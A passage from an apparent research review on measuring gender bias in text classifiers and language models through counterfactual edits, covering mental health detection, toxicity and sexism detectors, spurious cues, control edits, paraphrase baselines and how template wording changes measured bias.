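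Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*. They used eight sets of texts about mental health, six of them from Reddit, and asked models to detect stress, judge the risk of suicide or identify the cause of someone's distress. For ten language models, from a very small one to GPT-4, they left the texts unedited and described the writer in the prompt, as in "Given the post from a Black female youth". For four networks of the BERT family, they put the description in the text itself. They tested each text with 60 descriptions. Two gave only a gender, others gave a race, religion, nationality, sexuality or age, and the rest combined several of these.

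The fairness measure was equalized odds, which compares groups by how often a model finds true cases and how often it raises false alarms. The two groups contained the same posts, described once as a woman's and once as a man's, so a gap between them reflects the model's response to the description and not any difference between the posts of real men and women.

Wang and colleagues report that the models did relatively well on gender and age and worse on religion and nationality. They measured the gap as a difference between two groups for gender, but as a standard deviation for the fifteen nationalities. If error rates varied equally in both cases, the difference would on average be slightly larger than the standard deviation, so the choice of measure does not explain why gender looks better. GPT-4's published gaps of 10.1% on emails from cancer patients and 38.8% on Reddit posts about stress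 can't serve as gender figures because they are averages over every kind of identity.

Wang and colleagues write that the models may detect mental health problems more often in posts labelled as a woman's. The claim is plausible, but they support it with little more than one example, a post about stress over workload and responsibilities, and give no count.

The prompts also complicate the results. In some runs, Wang and colleagues first showed the models three worked examples whose reasoning uses the writer's identity. In one, the reasoning is that a "Buddhist Chinese female" may get on well with a colleague because of a cultural emphasis on harmony. A model that reasons the same way is following the prompt. The runs without worked examples are a cleaner test, but they too lack a control. Every version names some identity for the writer, so it is impossible to tell whether "female" raised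 the number of positive answers or "male" lowered it.

When the prompt told GPT-4 to check its diagnosis for demographic bias and adjust it, the average gap on the stress posts fell from 38.2% to 31.6%. The remaining gap is still large, and the average again covers all identities together.

Newer work on depression uses clinical material and shows exactly how the gender cue gets into the data, which the studies of posts do not. In the interviews behind *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, 24 of the 63 women in the training set were depressed (38.1%), compared with 19 of the 79 men (24.1%). The odds of depression were 1.94 times as high for women. A classifier that learned exactly this pattern, and nothing else about gender, would add 0.66 to the log-odds when the speaker's gender was changed from male to female, which would raise a score of 0.50 to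 0.66. The two rates were nearly equal in the test set, so a classifier that relied on gender would lose accuracy there. The same could happen to a depression classifier for posts if women and men were depressed at different rates in its training data.

### Size, direction and null results

Gender words usually move these classifiers less than words for other identities do. The Dutch classifier changed its labels on harmless sentences about six times as often for sexuality as for gender, and the commercial services and the mental health models showed the same pattern. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) report a classifier that scored a request for a funny picture celebrating Jewish culture at 0.39 for hate and the same request about Catholic culture at 0.02. In a request for a textbook chapter on humour, "Black" scored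 0.37 and "Caucasian" 0.0. They chose these cases as striking examples, but the gaps are still much larger than Marcé and Poliak's half a percentage point.

A likely reason is that people mention men and women in every kind of text. A classifier is trained on thousands of harmless posts containing "woman", so the word can't become as strong a sign of abuse as "gay" was in the Wikipedia comments. This explanation fits false alarms better than missed abuse. Of the seven groups in Wang and Song's test, women had the largest excess of missed hate speech in the two models with the widest gaps, so a test that uses only harmless sentences would understate these models' gender bias.

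The direction of the shift depends on the task and on whose gender the tester edits. Naming a man as the author made tweets look very slightly more offensive, while mentioning a woman made texts look slightly more hateful to the commercial services. Two of the newest results seem to contradict each other. The models in Sharma and colleagues' test rated people's behavior more harshly when it was directed at a woman, but the models in Wang and Song's test rated hostile statements about women more leniently. The two studies used different models, which may fully explain the difference. Language models may also tend to read a statement about a woman as part of a personal dispute. That would make them more likely to side with her when judging who behaved badly, but less likely to flag the statement when judging whether it attacks a group, though nobody has tested this directly.

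The direction of the effect also varies in health. Wang and colleagues' remark suggests that calling a writer female makes a diagnosis of distress more likely. In the emergency records that Young and Matthews edited, when DeepSeek's urgency rating changed, it was more often lower for the female version. A model could both attribute more distress to women and rate their physical complaints as less urgent, but the texts and models are too different to establish that.

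The null results are weaker evidence than their wording suggests. Guo and colleagues looked at too few tweets to rule out an effect of a few percentage points, and two of Marcé and Poliak's three classifiers apparently couldn't distinguish most of the names. A study that reports only the effect of swapping one gender word for another can also miss a classifier that counts both words as evidence of abuse, as one trained on Sobhani and Delany's first set of tweets would.

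## When a gender word is a misleading cue and when it changes the meaning

The charge that a classifier is biased rests on an argument in four steps:

1. The two versions of a post differ only in gender.
2. Gender has no bearing on the post's right label.
3. A sound classifier would therefore give both versions the same score.
4. So if the scores differ, the classifier relies on gender as a misleading cue.

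Control edits can show whether an edit changed more than gender. But even when an edit changes only gender, the correct label can change because of what the label means.

### Pairs that deserve different scores

Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as an example of an asymmetric pair. Forum users often use "gay" as an insult and rarely use "straight" as one, so only the first sentence is likely to be toxic. A classifier that scored the two alike would either miss an insult or flag a harmless remark. An invented example with gender words is "you throw like a girl" and "you throw like a boy".

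Their remedy is to judge a toxicity classifier mainly on comments that people have labelled harmless, partly because swaps in these comments produce more pairs that deserve equal scores. Suppose "gay" is the only one of 35 identity terms that works as an insult in "That's so ___". If a tester starts from the toxic version, all 34 swaps are harmless, so no pair deserves equal scores. If the tester starts from "That's so straight", 33 of the 34 swaps deserve the same score as the original. The other reason is that people who write a comment based on a stereotype usually name the group it is about, so most such comments are already among the toxic ones.

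The argument about numbers doesn't carry over to gender. If the list contains only "girl" and "boy", the harmless "you throw like a boy" has one possible swap, which turns it into an insult. The remedy then works only if people write "like a girl" much more often than "like a boy". That is plausible for real posts, but in templates the tester uses each word equally often, so the rest of the sentence has to determine the label whichever word fills the slot.

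Garg and colleagues also note that a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the swap produces "white power". They add that in other tasks, such as sentiment analysis, asymmetric pairs may not be concentrated under one label, so a tester can't avoid them by leaving out a single label.

Asymmetric pairs also matter when developers try to repair a classifier. Garg and colleagues retrained theirs with a penalty for any difference in log-odds between a comment and its swapped versions. The strongest penalty cut the average gap on harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.002 and hardly changed the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones. Among test comments with identity terms, however, the retrained classifier missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. The retrained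 classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterpart.

Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve the problem. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, probably because the penalty made the network represent the identity words in almost the same way wherever they appeared.

A classifier can also give two posts the same score and be wrong about both. Another version of the classifier replaced every identity word on the list with the same placeholder, so swapping one of those words for another could not change the score. It scored "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 each, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would wrongly flag both.

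### What makes a cue misleading

Informally, a correlation is spurious when a classifier depends on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives this idea a causal definition. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to an attribute, such as the stated gender, if its prediction for any post would be the same had that attribute been different and everything else stayed the same. In symbols, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the classifier and X(z) is the text as it would have been with the attribute set to z.

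A link between an attribute and a label is called purely spurious if it comes only from outside the text, through a common cause of both or the way the data was collected. Suppose a researcher builds a training set with women's posts from a depression support group and men's posts from a football forum. "Woman" will then predict depression, although stating a gender doesn't make a post more depressed. The part of each post that gender doesn't affect would be enough to estimate the label.

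The definition makes the test precise, but the analyst still has to decide beforehand whether gender should matter. Veitch and colleagues write that whether a dependence is spurious is a judgement for each analyst and use. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this causal idea with a stricter one, under which any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In a depression classifier, the stricter view would count both "hopeless" and "woman" as spurious cues, while the causal view would count only "woman", since changing "hopeless" to "hopeful" changes what the writer reports.

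Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that researchers use "spurious" for words that play very different roles. In a film review, replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name leaves the sentiment as it was. Removing "not" from "the film is not good" reverses it, although "not" alone doesn't make a review negative. They describe the difference with two probabilities:

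- The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if another word replaced this one, in a text that has both the word and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text without the label would produce the label.

"Spielberg" is low on both necessity and sufficiency. A swap test suits words like this, because any change in the prediction is a fault. "Not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good classifier has to use it in combination with the words around it, and its prediction should often change when a word like "not" is swapped.

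### Insults, pregnancies and gender prediction

A gender word can determine whether a post is sexist. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, studied sexist posts that crowd workers had changed as little as possible to make them non-sexist. In 79% of cases the workers added or removed a gender word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". A sexism detector that gave these two sentences the same score would be wrong about one of them.

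Swapping in "men" is harder to judge. "Men should not commentate on sport" is sexist if the definition of sexism covers both sexes, but not if the label means hostility to women, so the tester has to settle the definition before interpreting a shift. The templates in Wang and Song's test come from HateCheck, a benchmark in which each template has the same correct label whichever of the seven groups it names, so the leniency towards hostile statements about women was an error. But even in HateCheck, the correct label can depend heavily on the definition of hate. All four models misclassified the same 26 texts, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". The benchmark counts such abuse as not hateful, while the models' labels fit a broader definition of hate.

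To test whether a sexism detector relies too much on a gender word, a tester can keep the word and change the rest of the post, for example to "Females commentate on sport every weekend". Joshi and colleagues warn that the result then also depends on the new context. They illustrate this with classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, which tend to predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. A network called RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on one set of sentence pairs that share their words but don't follow from each other, and 93.6% of the time on another set built for the same purpose. The first set used constructions that were rare in the training data, so it tested more than the reliance on shared words.

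A post about pregnancy gives a similar result for a different reason. Suppose a classifier flags possible pregnancies, perhaps for a study of medicines, and is given the invented post "two weeks late and sick every morning". After "I am a woman", the post most obviously refers to a missed period. After "I am a man", the writer may be late with the rent. The classifier should score the first version higher, but it should not give the second a score of zero, because a trans man can be pregnant. The gender word is needed to interpret this post, but it is not enough to indicate pregnancy, since most posts by women have nothing to do with pregnancy. An abuse filter should score both versions the same, because the writer's gender has no bearing on whether this post is abusive.

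The task in the Twitter profile collection is to predict gender, so an inserted gender word names what the classifier is supposed to predict, and a classifier whose score didn't change would be broken.

Whether gender is irrelevant therefore depends on the particular post and label. The most direct check is to ask people. Joshi and colleagues suggest replacing the word automatically and then collecting new labels for the edited texts. If each reader sees only one version of a post and both versions get the same label, the pair is suitable for the test.

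### A detector that learns the gender word too well

Developers sometimes add minimally edited posts to the training data so that a classifier learns what makes a post sexist rather than incidental features of one dataset. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* that this can turn a necessary word into a misleading cue. They trained BERT and a simpler word-weighting classifier to detect sexism, either on original posts alone or on a mixture in which a quarter of the posts were sexist posts edited to be harmless. They tested the classifiers on posts from another source that all contained gender words, 1,178 of them sexist and 1,046 harmless.

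| Sexism detector and its training data | Harmless posts flagged | Sexist posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original posts | 16% | 64% |
| BERT, with edited posts | 37% | 33% |
| Word weights, original posts | 19% | 71% |
| Word weights, with edited posts | 29% | 56% |

The edited data made both detectors flag more posts of every kind. BERT raised about 220 more false alarms and missed about 365 fewer sexist posts. The average of its accuracy on sexist posts and its accuracy on harmless posts rose only from 60% to 65%. Much of the change therefore came from BERT becoming more likely to flag any post with a gender word in it.

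The editing itself is the likely cause. If "Females should not commentate on sport" is sexist and the same sentence about AI is not, only the word "females" marks the first as sexist, so the algorithm gives that word more weight. Changing gender words was the most common kind of edit. Detectors trained only on this kind had the highest rate of false alarms on a set of test sentences about women. This could harm women who describe sexism they have faced, since their posts contain the same words.

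The effect isn't universal. When Sen and colleagues trained BERT on edited hate speech, its false alarm rate on the HateCheck sentences fell from 24% to 8%. More than half of the edits changed emotional words, which may have taught the classifier to recognise praise such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest using different kinds of edits together.

Inserting "I am a woman" into a harmless post would expose the sexism detector's fault. No reader would call the edited post sexist, so a rise in its score would show that the detector relies on a misleading cue. "Females" is still a valid cue in the sentence about sport.

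### Shifts that a good classifier should show

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, tried to separate desirable shifts from undesirable ones. They scored about 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico, Ghana, the Philippines and Jamaica with Perspective. For each country, they listed the words that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores. They then replaced "person" with these words in 33 template sentences of varying toxicity. With the original word, "The person is there" scored 0.05, "I really dislike person" 0.45 and "Person sucks" 0.89.

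A grouping algorithm sorted the words by how they moved the 33 scores. The examples below are from India.

| Effect on the template scores | Examples | What the shift suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them, most in the middle of the scale | "muslim", "feminist", "women" | A misleading cue |
| Raises nearly all of them to a very high level | "morons", "scum" | Correct use of an insult |
| Raises low scores, with little effect on high ones | "presstitute", a slur for journalists | Weak recognition of an insult |
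| Hardly changes them | "wife", "journalist", "congi" | Correct for neutral words, a gap for slurs |

The size of a score shift therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is right. Perspective's score barely changed for "Congi", even though the word is a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party. Replacing "person" with "women" made harmless sentences more toxic, so a large shift can be correct there.

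A word that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds moves middling scores most, whether it is "women" or a mild insult, so the shape of the shift doesn't by itself show whether the shift is justified. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, raters found the group of words that included "women" and "muslim" no more offensive than the words that hardly changed the scores, which supports calling the shift a fault. In Nigeria, the corresponding group included "maggot" and "junkie" as well as "feminist", and raters found it slightly more offensive than the group of weakly recognised insults. The ratings compare whole groups, so they don't show whether the shift is justified for any single word.

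### Equal treatment as a default

Most fairness tests for language models assume that groups deserve identical treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 such tests and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require telling groups apart. Some have factual answers, such as which sex the American military draft applies to. Others rest on a stated value, such as that an accusation does more harm to a group when it repeats a stereotype about that group. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these questions.

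Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually made the results worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Adding such an instruction to a moderation prompt could therefore improve the result of a gender-word test while losing the distinction between "you throw like a girl" and "you throw like a boy". The experiment didn't cover moderation, so this risk is untested there.

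Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models decide whether group membership mattered to a question before answering it. This gave the best recognition of relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, but correcting a model's first decision sometimes left its final answers no better, or made them worse. When testing a classifier, it still makes sense to decide whether the pair is symmetric before looking at the scores.

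Changing a model's internals to reduce its reliance on gender stereotypes can also weaken its knowledge of what gender words mean. Veloso and Schütze switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped gender guesses in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the factually right answer, such as "she" for "woman", also fell, from 91% to 80%. A sexism detector built on the altered model would be worse at interpreting the gender words it needs.

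### Depression and base rates

The hardest case is a depression classifier that gives posts containing "I am a woman" higher scores because diagnosed depression is more common among women. The gender word is informative, but it doesn't change what the rest of the post reports.

Suppose that 10% of the women and 6% of the men on a site are depressed, and that, for both sexes, a certain kind of post is ten times as common among depressed users as among others. By Bayes' rule, the writer of such a post has a 53% probability of being depressed if she is a woman and 39% if he is a man. If the site had equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that ignored gender would give both a score of about 47%, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. Doctors use base rates in this way, and a classifier that does the same predicts better, as long as the rates are right.

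The case against letting the gender word change the score starts with what the score is used for. Adding "I am a woman" to the post about crying in the car doesn't change what the writer went through. If the score decides who sees an offer of help, then at a threshold of 0.5, two people whose posts differ only in the gender word are treated differently because of a fact about other people.

The rates may also be wrong. Training labels often record who was diagnosed rather than who is ill. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* cites a paper on why depression is more common among women and another on whether men report their symptoms differently, which could leave them under-diagnosed. If men are under-diagnosed, a classifier that learns the difference in diagnoses will miss the same men. And the rate that a classifier learns from "I am a woman" is the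 rate among women who chose to state their gender in a post, rather than among all women, and they may have had a reason to state it.

Base rates also change from one dataset to the next, as they did between the training and test interviews in that study. Veitch and colleagues consider cases where the label shapes the text, as depression shapes what people write. They prove that, among classifiers that ignore an attribute such as gender, the one that is best on the training data remains the best on new data in which the link between attribute and label has changed. The proof assumes that the overall rate of depression and its effect on people's writing stay the same, and that the link comes from common causes or data collection. If being a woman raises the risk of depression directly, part of the link is real, and the result applies less well.

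Gender might also change how strongly a sentence indicates depression. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* cites research whose title states that the main language markers of depression on social media depend on race. If something similar holds for gender, and men seldom write about crying, a man's post about crying would be stronger evidence of depression than a woman's. This would push the scores in the opposite direction from the base rate, and a single average shift would combine the two effects.

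In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Across 414 combinations of classifier and emotion, error rates were consistently higher on texts by men. The study did not test depression classifiers or the effect of gender words. But if depression classifiers also miss more cases among men, a lower starting score for men would make them miss even more.

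The stronger position is that a score presented as an assessment of the post should stay the same when only the stated gender changes. An operator who wants the probability that a person is depressed can adjust for gender base rates separately, using current figures. In the example above, that means adding 0.55 to the log-odds for a woman compared with a man. The adjustment is then visible, and the operator can correct it when the figures change or leave it out when the score decides who gets help.

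## Whether the gender word or the edit itself moved the score

Blaming gender when a classifier scores the "woman" version of a post higher means assuming that the two versions differ only in gender. Strictly, no two versions do, because gender can be added only through words, which also differ in length, position and familiarity. Before blaming gender, a tester has to measure how much the score moves when these other properties change and the gender stays the same.

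### What else the edit changes

Putting "I am a woman" in front of "cried in the car again today, no idea why" gives the writer a gender. It also lengthens the post by four words, moves "cried" from the first word to the fifth, and opens a casual post with a stiff sentence that few people would write there. A classifier could react to any of these changes. Dixon and colleagues' toxicity classifier reacted to length, and BERT reacted to gender-neutral names in Marcé and Poliak's tweets.

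Yang and colleagues describe such an edit as a compound treatment, a term from causal statistics. If some patients in a drug trial take a pill and others get an injection, "the effect of the drug" has a single value only if the two forms work equally well, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. That assumption is doubtful for a stated gender, because a tester can write it as "I am a woman", "28F" or "my husband thinks I'm overreacting", and each phrase also adds its own vocabulary and tone. A test of one phrase therefore measures the effect of that phrase rather than the effect of gender alone.

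Inserting text makes it hardest to tell whether the gender word or the edit itself moved the score. Changing "woman" to "man" keeps the length, grammar and position of the words, but inserting a sentence changes all three, so a difference in score from the unedited post may not be due to the gender word.

### Four versions of one post

The tester can separate the effect of the gender word from the effect of the edit itself by inserting other sentences of the same length. Suppose a neural network classifier for depression scores 200 posts unedited, then scores them again with each of four sentences added at the front.

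| Sentence added | What it brings | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a Tuesday" | Four more words | 0.030 |
| "I am a person" | Four more words, about the writer | 0.035 |
| "I am a man" | The same, with a male gender | 0.040 |
| "I am a woman" | The same, with a female gender | 0.060 |

A tester who tried only "I am a woman" would attribute a 0.06 rise in the score to stating a female gender. But half of that rise comes from adding any sentence at all. Another 0.005 comes from the sentence being about the writer, and the remaining 0.025 from using "woman" instead of "person". For "I am a man", three quarters of the rise comes from the extra sentence. The difference between "woman" and "man" is the relevant measure of whether the classifier treats men and women differently, and it is 0.02, a third of the uncontrolled result. Comparison with the "person" version also shows that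 the classifier reacts mainly to "woman", since "man" barely raises the score above "person".

The control sentences are not perfect either. Hardly anyone writes "I am a person", and a classifier might react to the oddness. "I am a student" sounds more natural but suggests an age. Using several neutral sentences and several irrelevant ones makes the result depend less on any one of them. In posts that describe somebody else, the tester can change only the pronouns instead of adding text. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction* (2026) did this with profiles of Alex Wilson, a name that suits either sex. The models' average ratings were 5.39 for the male version, 5.28 for the female and 5.32 for the gender-neutral one, and the differences were small enough to be chance. In their emergency records, Young and Matthews included a version without name or gender but kept the patient's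 age because it is medically useful.

A tester can check whether a contrast of 0.02 is more than chance by comparing the "woman" and "man" versions of the same post. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.08 across 200 posts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.08/√200, or about 0.006, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.009 to 0.031. If the tester instead added the "woman" sentence to 200 posts and the "man" sentence to 200 others, the large differences between posts would make the estimate less precise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 among the scores, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.07, which includes zero. The same paired comparison works for "woman" against "person" and for "person" against the irrelevant sentence.

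### Gender swaps against matched paraphrases

The fair control for swapping a gender word is changing some other word. Yang and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.2 paraphrase each text, aiming to change the same share of tokens as the gender edit did. In a Reddit post about arms that ache after sneezing, the gender edit changes one of 58 tokens ("28F" to "28M"), and so does the paraphrase ("somewhat intense" to "fairly intense"). For 196 of 200 gender edits, the two shares were within half a percentage point of each other.

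The size of the control edit matters because heavier paraphrases change more answers. In 100 medical cases, Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens in steps from 5% to 60%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, changed its answer on whether the patient could manage at home in about 6% of cases after the lightest paraphrase and 14% after the heaviest. On whether the patient should be seen in person, the figures were 5% and 13%. A control that edits too much would therefore hide a gender effect, and one that edits too little would make ordinary sensitivity to edits look like bias. Their measure divides the number of changed tokens by the length of the original, so adding "I am a woman" to the nine-word post about the car changes about 44% of it. Inserting gender words into short posts is a heavy edit and needs an equally heavy control.

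Yang and colleagues tested two models on 919 medical exam questions, leaving out those in which the patient's gender matters to the answer. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, changed its answers at nearly the same rate after gender swaps (14.9%) as after paraphrases (14.1%). The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. A gap of that size would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so the larger model probably does react to gender. But the paraphrase rate suggests that about four in five of its changes reflect sensitivity to small edits of any kind. The larger model was steadier overall, which may be why a small gender effect was detectable.

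They then revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 cases made up of health questions from Reddit and summaries of cancer patients. Its creators had concluded that changes of gender and tone influence language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues had two Llama models answer three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the writer sound uncertain, or made the language more colourful. With five measures of change, this came to 120 tests. They lowered the significance threshold from the usual 5% to about 0.4%, because so many tests would produce several false positives at 5%.

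Only five tests passed, all for colourful language in the smaller model, and none of the 60 gender tests did. The gender edits also did not beat a cruder control, in which the researchers put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of the case.

A simpler control is to run the same text twice and see how often the answer changes. Young and Matthews measured this variation because language models are not fully repeatable, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Yang and colleagues found this control too lenient. They drew ten answers to each text and compared the edited cases with the originals. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answers to two of the three questions by more than repeated sampling would explain, but by no more than a paraphrase did. Across all the edits, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed changes larger than the sampling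 noise, but in 12 of those 14 the changes were no larger than those from a paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

*Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2025) reports a similar result for text closer to a mental health screen. Language models labeled narratives by Boston police officers (median length 81 words) for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Changing the person's sex or race affected the labels little more than chance would.

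### How much a null result can carry

A control that rejects nearly everything might be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words in the 100 cases and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. They also asked the question after raising each patient's age by one year, which should have no effect, and found none except for one borderline result in the smaller model. The method can therefore detect a huge effect and seldom finds an effect where none exists. The effects that matter in bias testing are much smaller than the effect of swapping gender words here, and it is less certain in advance whether they exist than it was in the age test.

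With 100 cases, the flip rate can miss modest effects. If both the gender edit and the paraphrase flipped about 10% of answers, independently of each other, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. The gender edit would need to flip some 11 points more than the paraphrase to pass the strict threshold, so a real excess of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, which favoured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, two measures of agreement between the old and new answers did as badly as the flip rate. In one setting, the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, and the agreement measures could not detect an effect of any size. When there was no effect, the tests gave a false alarm about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

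Yang and colleagues warn against reading their null results as proof that gender has no effect. A null result means only that they could not distinguish the effect of the gender edit from that of a paraphrase. The paraphrases may also be imperfect controls. "Fairly intense" pain is not quite the same as "somewhat intense" pain, and if a paraphrase shifts the meaning, the gender edit needs a larger effect to pass the test.

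Another reason for caution is that the tests on the medical cases do not measure whether the answers changed in favour of women or men. A gender word could change barely more answers than a neutral edit, yet most of those changes could favour the same gender, as happened with DeepSeek in the emergency records.

Yang and colleagues took 70 of the yes-or-no scenarios from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. Changing the person from male to female raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 0.33 on average, and changing male to non-binary raised them by 0.70. Neither change, nor any of the twelve for race and age, had a larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But these tests also ignored direction, so they don't show whether the female version raised the log-odds more consistently than a paraphrase would have.

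Yang and colleagues did test direction in the biographies of professors and nurses, and there they found a gender effect. The log-odds of "professor" fell by about half a unit, and the drop stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 in both models, in a separate set of 1,724 biographies and with a fixed sentence as the control. In that smaller set, the regression still showed a clear effect in the smaller model but the flip rate no longer did, so a tester who reported only flip rates could have declared that model unbiased.

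### Different wordings, different verdicts

A control edit removes the effect of adding or changing text, but the remaining difference in scores still comes from one particular sentence. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded well-known test templates by hand, keeping their meaning, and measured the bias of the same kind of network again. For example, they changed "The situation makes ___ feel ___", a template from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, to "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation".

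Of 40 rewordings of seven sentiment templates, 13 led to a different conclusion about gender bias from the original wording. In nine, a bias in favour of men disappeared. In three, a bias appeared where the original had shown none, and in one, the bias switched to favouring women. In toxicity templates covering many identities, rewording reduced the differences between identity words in false alarms by 25% but increased the differences in missed toxic sentences by 127%.

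Across all their tasks, Seshadri and colleagues report changes in measured bias ranging from an 81% fall to a 162% rise, with the two extremes coming from different tasks. The 162% rise is in the share of negative traits that a language model linked more strongly to male words than to female ones, which went from 21% with the original template to an average of 55% with the rewordings. Since 50% would be an even split, the rewordings on average put the model closer to balance, even though the change is reported as a rise in bias. Among the individual rewordings, changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 71% and changing "is" to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%, so a tester could have reported a strong association with either gender by choosing a different verb.

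In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that small choices in how a benchmark is built can change which model looks least biased. In one of their two benchmarks, a model decides whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as one where an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time. Bias is measured by how often the model's decision changes when "he" becomes "she". Selvam and colleagues added clauses ("who just returned from the beach"), inserted adjectives or replaced words with synonyms. One model looked less biased than another on the original sentences but more biased once a clause described the client. In the other benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, negating the verbs cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40. Using only a random tenth of the occupation words changed the ranking of three models.

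The same wording change raised the measured bias of some models and lowered that of others, so there is no standard correction for wording. These experiments used templates and networks that are now old, and real posts vary more naturally than templates do. But inserting the same "I am a woman" into every post also makes that sentence a template.

The practical solution is to use several wordings and positions and treat them as a sample. Suppose five versions, from "I am a woman" at the start of a post to "(28F)" at the end, give contrasts with their male counterparts of 0.02, 0.035, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.005. The average is 0.02, as before, but with only five wordings, the 95% interval for the effect of stating a gender runs from about 0.004 to 0.036. Adding thousands of posts would make each of the five figures more precise but would not narrow that interval much, because most of the remaining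 uncertainty comes from the choice of words.

Even a well-controlled result for one classifier is weak evidence about another. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three language models answer invented patients' questions about mental health and had other models label the advice, for instance as a suggestion to seek care. The labels differed most with the writing style of the questions and did not differ significantly with the patients' gender or race. For one comparison of styles, two labelling models gave opposite results on the same answers, both statistically significant.

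### When naming a man is unusual

Some wording effects may fall on one gender more than the other. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026, first posted in 2024), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues filled sentences such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage" with different racial groups and had language models judge the sentiment. Many of the models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative unusually often when the sentences named White people. The pattern appeared with three sets of templates, both in models trained for the task and in models that were only prompted. Tests of gender showed the same tendency for sentences that named men, though it was less often statistically significant.

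They doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. They instead point to markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. English texts often say "female CEO" but seldom "male CEO", and mention that someone is White less often than that someone is Black. A template that names the default group is therefore unusual, and the models may make more mistakes on it. If so, "I am a man" and "I am a woman" are not equally natural, even though they have the same length and grammar, and swapping them introduces a difference that no paraphrase control would remove.

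Kohankhaki and colleagues say this remains a conjecture. Testing it would mean training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally often. For gender, another possible explanation is that some models do judge men more harshly, as the Reddit verdicts that Sharma and colleagues collected suggest. The racial distortion may be fading, since the spread between groups in wrongly negative labels was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for the more recent Llama-3-8B.

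Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing the plain text alongside the versions that name a group. They add that text with no stated group does not simply represent the default group, because people of every kind leave their identity out. A simpler precaution for social media posts is to insert "28M" and "28F". Because "28M" is ordinary on Reddit, this pair avoids a sentence that may sound strange for only one of the two genders.

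### A defence without a paraphrase, and a built-in control

*Sense and Sensitivity*, a larger benchmark released in September 2026 by several of the MedPerturb researchers, answers part of the criticism. It compares the models with physicians, who judged the same cases but never saw two versions of one case. It does not add a paraphrase control. Its stated question is whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not. The figures below show how often each group agreed with the physicians' majority view of the original case on whether the patient should be seen in person.

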